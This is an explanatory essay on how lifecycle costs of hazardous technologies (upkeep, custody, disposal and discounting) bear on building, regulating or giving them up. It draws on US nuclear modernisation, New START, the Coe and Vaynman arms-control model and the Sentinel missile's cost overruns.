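# Lifecycle costs of hazardous technologies and how they shape regulation and restraint

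## What lifecycle costs are and how they enter a decision

The lifecycle cost of a technology is everything it costs from the first research to final disposal, accidents included. The idea matters most for hazardous technologies, those whose failure, theft or misuse can do serious harm. Examples include nuclear and chemical weapons, nuclear power stations, oil wells, underground fuel tanks and, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Someone has to maintain, guard and eventually dispose of these technologies, and that work can continue long after the people who approved the purchase have retired. People working on arms control and environmental policy have long asked whether these later costs make governments build less, regulate more or give a technology up. The same question has come up more recently for AI.

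A life cycle cost estimate covers all the labour, material and other effort that goes into developing, producing, running and disposing of a programme, according to *Types of Cost Estimates*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. How the total divides between these stages depends a good deal on the engineering. Aircraft, ships and computer systems typically have running costs that are large relative to their development and purchase costs, because crews can bring them in for repair and their many users need repeated training. Spending on satellites goes mainly into research, because they can't be brought back for repair.

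### The stages of cost

Nuclear weapons illustrate almost every stage. The first is research and development, on which the US Navy expects to spend $6.3 billion through 2031 for its new Columbia-class missile submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026). Building the submarines will cost about $146 billion. The next stage is upkeep, the yearly cost of keeping a technology working, including staff and spare parts. Upkeep for the new American missiles, bombers and submarines together will cost at least $430 billion over their lifetimes, compared with at least $516 billion to acquire them. Upgrades are larger jobs done every decade or every few decades. Converting several older versions of the B61 bomb into a single new one, the B61-12, cost about $8 billion.

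Custody means guarding and accounting for dangerous items so that nobody steals, loses or misuses them. Its cost is hard to find in a budget because guards and fences are counted as part of the cost of running a base. One cost that does appear separately is that of Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme through which the United States helped former Soviet states to secure and destroy their weapons. Brookings' *Estimated 1998 Spending on U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Weapons-Related Programs* lists $400 million for the programme, though some of that money paid for destruction rather than guarding.

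Retirement cost is the cost of dismantling, destroying or cleaning up a technology at the end of its use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts this cost for the American nuclear arsenal as it stood in 1996 at $20 billion for dismantling weapons and disposing of surplus nuclear material, and $320 billion for dealing with toxic and radioactive waste from five decades of production. Accidents can add costs at any stage. In December 2022 a B-2 bomber malfunctioned in flight and caught fire after landing, and the fleet went from 20 aircraft to 19.

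Stephen Schwartz and colleagues added up these costs for the United States in *Atomic Audit* (1998), which Physics Today (1998) described as the first thorough assessment of the price of the US arsenal. From 1940 to 1996 the programme cost at least $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars, and more than $5.8 trillion with future clean-up and dismantling. Developing, testing and building the explosives took $409 billion, or 7% of the larger sum. The other 93% included deploying the weapons, targeting and controlling them, and defending against other countries' weapons, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. A lot of that was also hardware, so the 93% was not all upkeep. The figures do show that the cost of building nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the full cost of having an arsenal.

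### Which costs count in a decision

A full lifecycle estimate includes money already spent, whoever paid it, according to GAO's *Including All Costs in a Life Cycle Cost Estimate*. That total suits an audit, but a decision about what to do next should count only avoidable costs, the future spending that the decision can still prevent. *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guide to weighing costs and benefits, tells analysts to ignore sunk costs, meaning money that no present decision can recover. For example, the Pentagon spent more than $7 billion in the 2000s and 2010s on extending the life of its Minuteman III missiles. That money is gone whether or not the Air Force replaces them. The past work is relevant to that choice only because it affects what the missiles can still do and helps analysts estimate the cost of refurbishing them again.

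Retirement costs fit this division awkwardly. The cost of disposing of a reactor or a warhead is fully avoidable until someone builds it. After that, the owner is liable for the cost and can choose only when to pay.

Who pays also matters. An external cost falls on people other than the one who causes it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by British MPs, examines a nuclear power station that will cost an estimated £40.5–47.7 billion to build. If the cost reaches the top of that range, electricity consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion over the station's 60 years of operation, while private investors put in an extra £30 million. Taxpayers will also cover any final shortfall in the money for dismantling the plant. Governments can make owners bear such costs through liability law or financial assurance, which is a bond, fund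 or insurance policy that proves in advance that an owner can pay.

When a government owns a hazardous technology, the people whose costs it leaves out of its accounts are often its own citizens, at least for a while. Physics Today's summary of *Atomic Audit* lists $2.1 billion for victims of nuclear weapons work, about 0.04% of the total. Those people were harmed well before they received any payment. Foreigners are in an even weaker position, because OMB tells analysts to calculate net benefits for people in the United States and report effects abroad separately.

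### Present value and the discount rate

A sum due in 40 years weighs less on a decision than the same sum due today. Money set aside now can earn a return in the meantime, and people tend to prefer benefits sooner and bills later. Analysts therefore convert each future cost into its present value, what it is worth today after discounting, and add up the results:

C = Σ c(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here C is the present value of the whole lifecycle cost, and Σ means adding up every year from now (t = 0) to the last year in which a cost falls due. The term c(t) is the cost expected in year t, in constant prices. The discount rate r is the yearly percentage by which future costs are marked down, written as a decimal (0.03 for 3%). Each cost is divided by (1 + r) once for every year until it falls due. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from the White House office that reviews regulations,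 gives the example of a $200 million cost due in a year's time, which at 7% counts as $187 million today. Inflation is a separate adjustment. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance, tells analysts to take inflation out first and warns against adding the inflation rate to the discount rate.

Uncertain costs go into c(t) at their expected value, which is the size of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. An accident that would cost 50 and has a 1% chance of happening each year adds 0.5 to c(t) every year.

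Governments use different values of the discount rate r, and some use more than one. OMB's 1992 circular sets 7% for public investments and regulations, roughly the pre-tax return on private investment at the time. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought the circular back into force after a short-lived revision. For cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to achieve a given end, the circular prescribes the Treasury's borrowing rate, which OMB (2026) puts at 2.0% after inflation over 30 years. Many comparisons of defence systems fall into this second group, so the US government may use 7% to evaluate a highway and 2% to choose between two missiles.

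Britain has cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. The change followed advice from Freeman and Groom (2026), whose *Green Book Discount Rate Review* also recommended lower rates for costs more than 30 years away. They doubted that any standard schedule of rates would suit nuclear decommissioning, which involves dismantling old reactors and cleaning up their sites, because the work lasts so long.

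### A worked example

Suppose a technology costs 10 to build, 1 a year to maintain for 40 years, and 20 to dispose of in year 40. The units could be billions of any currency.

| | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Upkeep | 40 | 23.1 | 13.3 |
| Disposal | 20 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 70 | 39 | 25 |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% increases construction's share of the total present value from about a quarter to about 40%. Disposal's share falls to almost nothing, even though disposal will cost twice as much as construction. Discounting is one reason why distant clean-up costs have so little influence on whether a government approves a project.

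By year 10, the 10 spent on building is sunk. The government can scrap the technology at once for 20, or keep it for the remaining 30 years, paying 1 a year and then 20 at the end. At a 3% discount rate, keeping it costs about 28 in present value, so scrapping it at once is cheaper. At 7%, that cost falls to about 15 and keeping it becomes cheaper, though only the discount rate has changed.

Delaying disposal by a year costs 1 in upkeep and saves a year's interest on the disposal cost of 20. At 3%, the interest is 0.6, so waiting loses money; at 7%, it is 1.4, so waiting saves money. The break-even rate is 5%, the yearly upkeep divided by the disposal cost, regardless of how many years are left. An owner who discounts at 7% will therefore reach the same result in year 20 and again in year 39, and will delay disposal each time.

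A high retirement cost can thus lock a government into keeping a technology. If disposal cost 5 instead of 20, scrapping in year 10 would be much cheaper than keeping, even at a 7% discount rate (5 against about 13). If it cost 40, keeping would be cheaper even at 3%. The disposal cost is a reason not to build in year 0, but it is a stronger reason not to scrap in year 10, because by then scrapping means paying it immediately. Freeman and Groom think that ordinary discounting handles lock-in poorly. They prefer real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. A government that used one before building would include the lost option of owing nothing in the cost of going ahead.

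External costs can also change the decision. If scrapping would end the accident risk above, worth 0.5 a year, then including that risk raises the cost of waiting a year at 7% to 1.5. This is just over the 1.4 saved, so scrapping becomes cheaper. But if the accident would harm only the neighbours, and the owner doesn't count that harm, the owner keeps the technology.

These calculations leave out the technology's benefits, which is a large omission. At a 3% discount rate, a government that values possession at more than 0.4 a year should keep the technology. Costs alone determine the decision only when the owner sees little use for it.

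### Building, regulating and giving up

Before a technology is built, every cost is still avoidable, so all of C bears on the decision to build, at least in principle. Regulation changes these costs. A rule that requires more guards or inspections raises c(t), and one that requires the owner to insure against accidents shifts an external cost to the owner. Either may lead an owner to stop without a ban. Limiting numbers or giving up a technology saves only the future costs of upkeep, custody and upgrades, and it brings the retirement cost forward. Rivals that agree on limits may also have to pay for verification, which means checking that each side keeps to the agreement.

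Restraint is a decision not to build a technology, to limit its numbers or to give it up. Such a decision can be reversed. After a policy review in 2010, the United States retired its last nuclear-armed cruise missile for use at sea. The first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018, the Biden administration scrapped the plan and Congress revived it. The Arms Control Association now puts expected spending on the new missile at $14.4 billion over five years. A government can also settle for something between keeping a weapon and scrapping it, and low upkeep makes this affordable. The Biden administration wanted to retire the B83-1, a very large bomb, but it remains in the stockpile with its maintenance money cut to a minimum.

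People disagree about how these costs affect restraint, and four views stand out. The first is that upkeep burdens all rivals, so each comes to see limits as a way to save money. The second is that governments pay whatever they think security requires, and cost affects little beyond which weapons they buy. The third is that costs restrain an owner only when the owner, rather than the neighbours or the taxpayer, has to pay them. The fourth is that the cheapest technologies are the hardest to restrain, because many people can afford them and giving them up saves little.

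## The view that upkeep costs push rivals towards limits

When two hostile states each build up their forces and neither gains on the other, both have spent the money for nothing. Both would have been better off agreeing on a lower level of forces, even if they neither liked nor trusted each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin used this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), one of the founding books of the arms control field. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war came, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

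The idea was bolder than it may now seem. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that an American who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s could sound "soft on Communism". Schelling and Halperin went further and argued that the two rivals had common interests even in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

Upkeep strengthens the argument because a limit can still save upkeep costs after the weapons have been paid for. An extra missile may also prompt the rival to buy one, so each side's decision can raise costs for both. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Reductions Save Money* quotes Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, who said in 2002 that nuclear weapons were expensive and took money away from soldiers' pay, and that "There is no incentive to keep more than you believe you need".

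Saving money has nevertheless been a secondary aim of arms control. Jervis describes the fear of surprise attack as the central concern of the early writers and of most theory since. If each side expects the other to strike first, each has a reason to attack before the other does. Arms control can reduce the advantage of striking first, but that sometimes requires more expensive weapons. Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that people who take this approach tend to favour missile submarines, which an attacker can't easily destroy. Submarines were also the most expensive part of the American modernisation plan when the Arms Control Association estimated its cost in about 2014. The abstract of *The Future of Arms Control*, another statement of the theory, includes lower costs among the aims but expresses doubt that agreements will always reduce the level of arms.

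### What New START could save

The clearest recent example is New START, which from 2011 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Less than a year before the treaty lapsed, Kimball (2025), head of the Arms Control Association, argued in *Curb the Skyrocketing Cost of U.S. Nuclear Modernization* for keeping its limits, partly because of cost. Kimball noted that the expected ten-year cost of American nuclear forces had reached $946 billion, 25% more than the previous estimate, and that Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III, was 81% over its 2020 cost estimate. Building beyond the treaty's limits would cost still more and make it even harder to maintain the existing force on time and on budget.

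The fullest estimate of that extra cost is in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020). The office estimated the cost of returning to the warhead levels in three earlier treaties. For the two higher levels, it compared a cheap method, loading more warheads onto each missile and bomber, with an expensive one, buying more missiles, submarines and bombers and loading them about as lightly as today. The sums below are in 2020 dollars and are in addition to the $240 billion the Pentagon already planned to spend on producing new missiles, submarines and bombers.

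| Deployed warheads | Method | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | No change to existing plans | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000–3,500 | More warheads per missile | $0.1 billion | 0 |
| 3,000–3,500 | More missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| 6,000 | More warheads per missile, plus some new missiles, submarines and bombers | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
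| 6,000 | Many more missiles, submarines and bombers | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

In the most expensive case, running costs would overtake the purchase price after 16 or 17 years. The total cost would probably be higher than the estimate, which leaves out the costs of making more warheads at the Energy Department, building any new bases and training facilities, and replacing the information inspectors used to gather. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Without them, the United States might want more satellites, and two recent ones for detecting missile launches cost about $1.1 billion each. A treaty can therefore save money even when neither side would have built more weapons without it.

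The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* used the figures to argue for extending the treaty. Lawmakers quoted in Inside Defense's *Dems call on Trump to extend New START Treaty* called a five-year extension "clearly the right financial and national security choice". The two governments did extend the treaty in early 2021, but the United States had a new president by then, so it is hard to give the savings much of the credit.

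The same figures show why the savings argument has limited force. The United States could roughly double its deployed warheads for $100 million, because its missiles have room for more. The expensive options, extra missiles and submarines, would probably not be ready before the late 2030s or early 2040s, and discounting makes costs that distant count for less. A government also saves nothing on weapons by signing a treaty if it would not have expanded its arsenal anyway. The United States may have been in that position, since soon after New START took effect the Pentagon concluded that no plausible Russian expansion would bring a significant military advantage, mainly because American submarines at sea would survive an attack.

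Some savings need no new treaty. The Arms Control Association found about $70 billion in savings over ten years without going below New START's limits. For example, eight submarines instead of twelve could carry the roughly 1,000 warheads planned for them and would save $16 billion over the decade. The Navy wanted twelve so that it could keep five close to their targets at all times, and a limit on warheads doesn't change that requirement. Still, rivals sometimes wait for each other before cutting. By 2013 American military leaders had concluded that they could manage with about a third fewer deployed warheads than New START allowed, and President Obama responded by seeking a new agreement with Russia.

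### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months ran out in August, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue.

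In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking about increasing its number of warheads. He added that it had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit some aircraft for nuclear use (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). His account is partisan, since he was blaming the United States for the treaty's end, but it is at least consistent with the budget estimate, in which reloading existing missiles costs very little.

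The Kremlin said in late September that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no talks on reductions (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

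These events are hard to reconcile with the view that cost drives restraint. Kimball had counted three occasions in the first months of Trump's second term when the president spoke about the massive cost of nuclear weapons and his interest in talks to "denuclearize". Yet Trump let the limits lapse while Putin was offering to keep them. The sticking point was China. Inspection was not an obvious obstacle, since the treaty had set up a system for it, and Kimball thought satellites would be enough if the two sides could not restart it. China had already come up in 2020, when the Congressional Budget Office summarised the case against extending the treaty. Opponents also complained about Russian violations of other agreements and about short-range weapons that New START did not cover, but none of the objections in the summary disputed the savings.

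A defender of the cost argument could fairly reply that ten months is too short a test, because most of the costs of a larger force would come decades later. But that delay also means those costs put little pressure on anyone yet.

### A model of the bargain

If limits save both sides money, their rarity is puzzling. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as the same kind of puzzle as war. In principle, two rivals could work out what each would gain from an arms race, settle on those terms and keep the money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. Maurer counts gaining an advantage over rivals among the main purposes of arms control, but Coe and Vaynman reply that the argument still holds, because a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

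Their model has two states. B may arm, and A watches for signs of it. They are in dispute over something worth 1 in every period, and each period runs as follows:

1. A offers B a share of what is in dispute, or takes costly action such as attacking B or starting an arms race. Costly action ends the game.
2. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A then sees at once that B is armed.
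4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A never gets a false alarm.

Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5% per period.

Without a deal, B arms whenever the expected gain is worth more than k, and A must either put up with this or pay to stop it. In a deal, A gives B a more generous share for as long as it detects no arming. If it detects any, both go back to behaving as they would have without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspections is possible if, and only if,

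δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B pays k now for an attempt to arm, which succeeds in the next period with probability λ. G is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished. On the left, S is the surplus, the value the two sides keep between them by having a deal. It is also the most A can offer B for complying, because A would do better without the deal if it offered more. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds and A sees the result (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

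Suppose that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and G = 10. The whole dispute is then worth 20 in present value, so G is half of that. The multiplier on S is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.266. If each attempt to arm costs 0.1, the temptation to cheat is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, and S must be at least 0.85 / 0.266 = 3.2. If an attempt costs 0.5, the temptation falls to 0.45 and S need only be 1.7, which makes a deal easier to sustain.

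A higher k also increases S. If A would tolerate B's arming without a deal, a deal saves the present value of the cost of B's repeated attempts. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix gives this as k / [1 − δ(1 − λ)], which is 6.9 times k with these numbers. A k of 0.5 gives a surplus of 3.4, twice what the deal needs. A k of 0.1 gives only 0.7, which is too little unless G is below about 3. If A would respond with an arms race instead, S is the total cost of that race to both sides.

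Coe and Vaynman's model includes a cost to B for acquiring weapons but no separate cost for keeping them. The simplest way to extend the model to cover upkeep is to subtract it from the value of being armed. Suppose the weapons cost B 0.2 a period for as long as it has them. The present value of that is 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4, which lowers G from 10 to 6. With k at 0.1, the surplus that a deal needs falls from 3.2 to 1.8, nearly as far as it did when k rose to 0.5. So a weapon that is cheap to acquire but expensive to keep may be almost as good a candidate for limits as one that is expensive to acquire. This assumes that B foresees the upkeep, can't escape it by scrapping the weapons early, and faces the same punishment as before if caught.

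The effect ends once k passes 0.95 in this example, because arming is then no longer worthwhile for B even without a deal, and the two sides have nothing to negotiate. Cost therefore helps treaties only when weapons are expensive but still worth having. The appendix also shows that when the two sides have no deal, a higher expected cost of arming makes war or an arms race more likely, because tolerating B's arming leaves them less to divide.

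Better detection can help a deal as much as higher costs can. If k stays at 0.1 and G at 10, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.5 halves the necessary surplus from 3.2 to 1.6.

### When inspections are too dangerous

A can improve its chance of detecting whether B is arming by using spies and satellites, or B can help by letting inspectors in. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, because B would open up until A was satisfied. In the model, a deal always saves something because arming always costs something, so the existence of savings can't explain why some rivals agree and most don't.

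Coe and Vaynman argue that cases differ in what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. For some weapons no level of inspection meets both conditions, so the rivals go on arming even though both would have liked to save the money. Coe and Vaynman leave the expense of inspections out of their model because it is usually negligible beside the costs of arming and war.

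Their starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. If Iraq had provably disarmed and the United States had lifted sanctions and left the regime alone, both countries would have avoided enormous costs, including those of the 2003 war. Only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing, because American intelligence could not check Iraq's claims by itself. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards.

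But the United States was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The security office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam's circle discusses whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

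Iraq shows that even very large savings may not produce a deal. The reason is more debatable, because many people have thought that Saddam kept the world guessing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, citing Gregory Koblentz (2018), who found no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

The Cold War is a better test of cost's role, because the arms race was expensive throughout but the two sides only occasionally agreed. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by the time of SALT I let each side monitor the other's missile silos without needing its permission. Between the world wars, spies and newspapers had made it possible to monitor the battleships limited by the 1922 naval treaty. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces, partly because inspectors would have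 discovered how depleted its stocks of war material were.

Medium-range missiles were harder to check because their launchers could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks on them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

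In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production facility. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 then eliminated all land-based missiles of this class on both sides.

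Jervis credits the progress of those years more to political change inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev than to technical ingenuity. The two explanations are compatible, since a government opening up its society has fewer secrets for inspectors to find. Soviet leaders may also have wanted to spend less, but the arms race was already hugely expensive in 1983, when the first round failed.

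## The view that governments pay whatever they think security requires

On the view that governments pay whatever they think security requires, officials decide what forces they need and then find the money. Cost affects which model of a weapon they buy, how many and how soon, but it rarely ends a programme they consider essential. The best evidence comes from the United States, which is replacing nearly its whole nuclear arsenal at once and has continued despite some very large cost increases.

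### The bill for American nuclear forces

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year.

| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and maintaining present and future forces | $357 billion |
| New and upgraded missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads | $309 billion |
| Rebuilding laboratories and production plants | $72 billion |
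| New command, communications and early-warning systems | $79 billion |
| Expected overruns | $129 billion |
| Total | $946 billion |

Two years earlier the office had projected $756 billion for 2023–2032. The 25% increase overstates how much more expensive the plans became. About $93 billion of the extra $190 billion is higher spending in the eight years that both projections cover. Another $65 billion comes from replacing two cheaper early years with two expensive later ones, and the remaining $33 billion comes from a larger allowance for overruns. But the new total leaves out retirement costs and at least $34 billion in further costs for the Sentinel missile, some of which will probably fall within the decade.

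Other countries are spending more too. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (2026). As a campaign group, ICAN has a reason to estimate high, but its American figure of $69.2 billion is close to the $66 billion the Congressional Budget Office found in the 2025 budget. Its figures for China ($13.5 billion) and Russia ($9.5 billion) are harder to check because those governments publish so little. American spending rose by about $12.4 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). That is roughly two-thirds of the worldwide increase.

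American spending, at least, rose with prices, as one would expect if the government considers the goods a necessity. But some of the increase may reflect greater fear of China and Russia, and the totals don't show how much.

### The case for paying

Peter Huessy of the National Institute for Deterrent Studies replied in RealClearWire to Kimball's call to curb these costs, describing the budget office's projection as a "ghost story". He estimates that the new missiles, submarines, bombers, warheads and command systems will take about 3.5% of the defence budget over the decade. The budget office also includes running costs and gets 8.4%, but a rich country can afford either share.

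Senators have reasoned in a similar way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its proposed defence budget as the largest in American history, adjusted for inflation, but only 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average. It justifies the spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

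However, the nuclear share of defence spending is growing. It was 3.9% in 2014 and will peak at 9.1% in 2031. The budget office expects competition for money to force difficult choices between weapons programmes. If the nuclear programmes keep getting priority, their cost will limit conventional weapons rather than nuclear ones.

Huessy also spreads Sentinel's price over its planned service life, to 2080, and gets $2.8 billion a year, which covers only the purchase. In 2020 the Pentagon's cost office estimated that the system would cost $95.8 billion to buy and up to $263.9 billion over its whole life cycle, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), a research group. The purchase was thus little more than a third of the total. An average also does not show that most of the purchase money is due in the early years, when discounting reduces it least.

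Huessy also argues that the United States would have to pay much of the bill even if it bought nothing new. He puts running costs at 60–65% of the projection, whereas the budget office's figure is 44% of planned spending. His number is about right only if running costs include rebuilding the laboratories and the warning systems, which brings the share to 62%. The argument also assumes that the United States keeps the same forces, but running costs are avoidable for a government willing to have fewer weapons.

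Still, having slightly fewer weapons saves little. For periods when old and new weapons serve side by side, the budget office assumes that half of the running costs are fixed and half vary with the number of weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the running costs of the Minuteman III, the current land-based missile, at more than $2 billion a year. If the same split applied to the Minuteman III, cutting the force from 400 missiles to 300 would save an eighth of that, or about $250 million a year. The Atlantic Council (2021) called the savings from a smaller missile force insignificant beside the whole cost of nuclear modernisation, which seems fair on these numbers. Abolishing the force would save much more, because the fixed half would go too, but successive policy reviews have insisted on keeping land-based missiles alongside submarines and bombers.

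Defenders of modernisation also blame today's costs on past thrift. Huessy says that Congress and successive presidents, encouraged by arms control groups, put off replacing the arsenal after the Soviet Union collapsed, so everything now needs replacing at once. A set of slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about the new bomber. Delaying its production by ten years would save an estimated $32 billion but might cost more in the long run. The argument has some merit, since the budget office reports that some delayed programmes have become more expensive and forced the military to patch up old weapons for longer. But Huessy doesn't count the large sums saved by going decades without buying new missiles.

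### Sentinel's price

Sentinel is a programme to replace the Minuteman III missiles along with their silos, launch centres and the cables that connect them. In 2015 the Air Force estimated that it would cost $62.3 billion to acquire. The Pentagon set an official baseline of $78 billion in 2020, then raised its estimate to $106 billion in December 2023 and $141 billion in July 2024. The Pentagon's figures are all in 2020 dollars, so inflation doesn't explain the 81% overrun. The average cost per missile, including its share of the rest of the programme, rose from $118 million to $214 million.

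Most of the recent increase came from the silos, the launch centres and the switch from Minuteman to Sentinel. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos. The general in charge gave asbestos as one of the reasons, according to *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* (Korda and Knight-Boyle, 2025). Planned military construction spending had nearly tripled even before that decision, from $6.9 billion in the baseline to $19 billion in the December 2023 estimate.

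An increase this steep triggers the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which ends a programme unless the Pentagon certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative exists and that managers can keep it under control. Breaking Defense reported that William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified Sentinel in July 2024. Losey (2026) writes in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the Pentagon had decided the missile was too critical to national security to cancel.

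Cost did change the programme. Losey reports that it had been heading for about $160 billion before the review, and the $141 billion figure was for what officials called a "reasonably modified" version. The Pentagon also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure it. The review is a poor guide to whether the missile was worth the money, because the department that certified it also wanted it. But it does show how little a price increase could do by itself, since the design and timetable changed but the decision to build the missile did not.

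On 5 December 2026 Wolfe (2026), in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, reported that Sentinel was close to regaining its approval. The U.S. Air Force had promised this by the end of the year in *Delivering deterrence* (2026), with a first launch from a test pad in 2027 and the first usable missiles in the early 2030s, instead of 2029 as originally planned. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) put the first flight later, in March 2028. In September the programme stacked an inert missile upright, and Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, described flight tests as still on track for 2027.

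The Air Force has begun dismantling its Minuteman missile system without knowing what the replacement, Sentinel, will cost. It took the first Minuteman silo out of service in autumn 2025 and was already dismantling parts of the system a year later, according to *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* (Tolman, 2026). In October 2026 it disclosed that it might have to buy land for 120 of the new silos. Yet the Pentagon had said in February that a new cost estimate would take until the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end*, 2026), and the figures were still not ready when Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* appeared. This makes it hard to believe that the price could decide whether Sentinel is built.

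### Extending the old missile

The arms control scholar Steve Fetter argued in 2019, in War on the Rocks' *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge*, that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars by extending the life of the Minuteman III instead of replacing it with Sentinel. The "sponge" is the land-based missile force, whose many silos would absorb an attacker's warheads. In *Forced Into the Right Decision*, Fetter (2026) concedes that the silos would have needed work either way, but he still has "little doubt" that an extension would have cost much less than continuing with Sentinel through the 2030s.

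According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Saving Billions on the US Nuclear Deterrent*, another round of Minuteman III upgrades would cost less than a sixth as much as Sentinel, even at three times the $7 billion spent on earlier upgrades. The paper also cites an Air Force general who told Congress in 2019 that engineers could renew the missile's guidance and propulsion one more time, though he preferred to replace it. If the silos also needed rebuilding, the comparison would understate the cost of keeping the old missile.

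Supporters of Sentinel answer with an official estimate that keeping the Minuteman III until 2075 would cost $38 billion more than replacing it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Debate on the ICBM Fleet Just Got a Whole Lot Easier* argues that a shorter extension would save little, because the Air Force would have to pay for most of the new components no matter how long the missile stayed in service.

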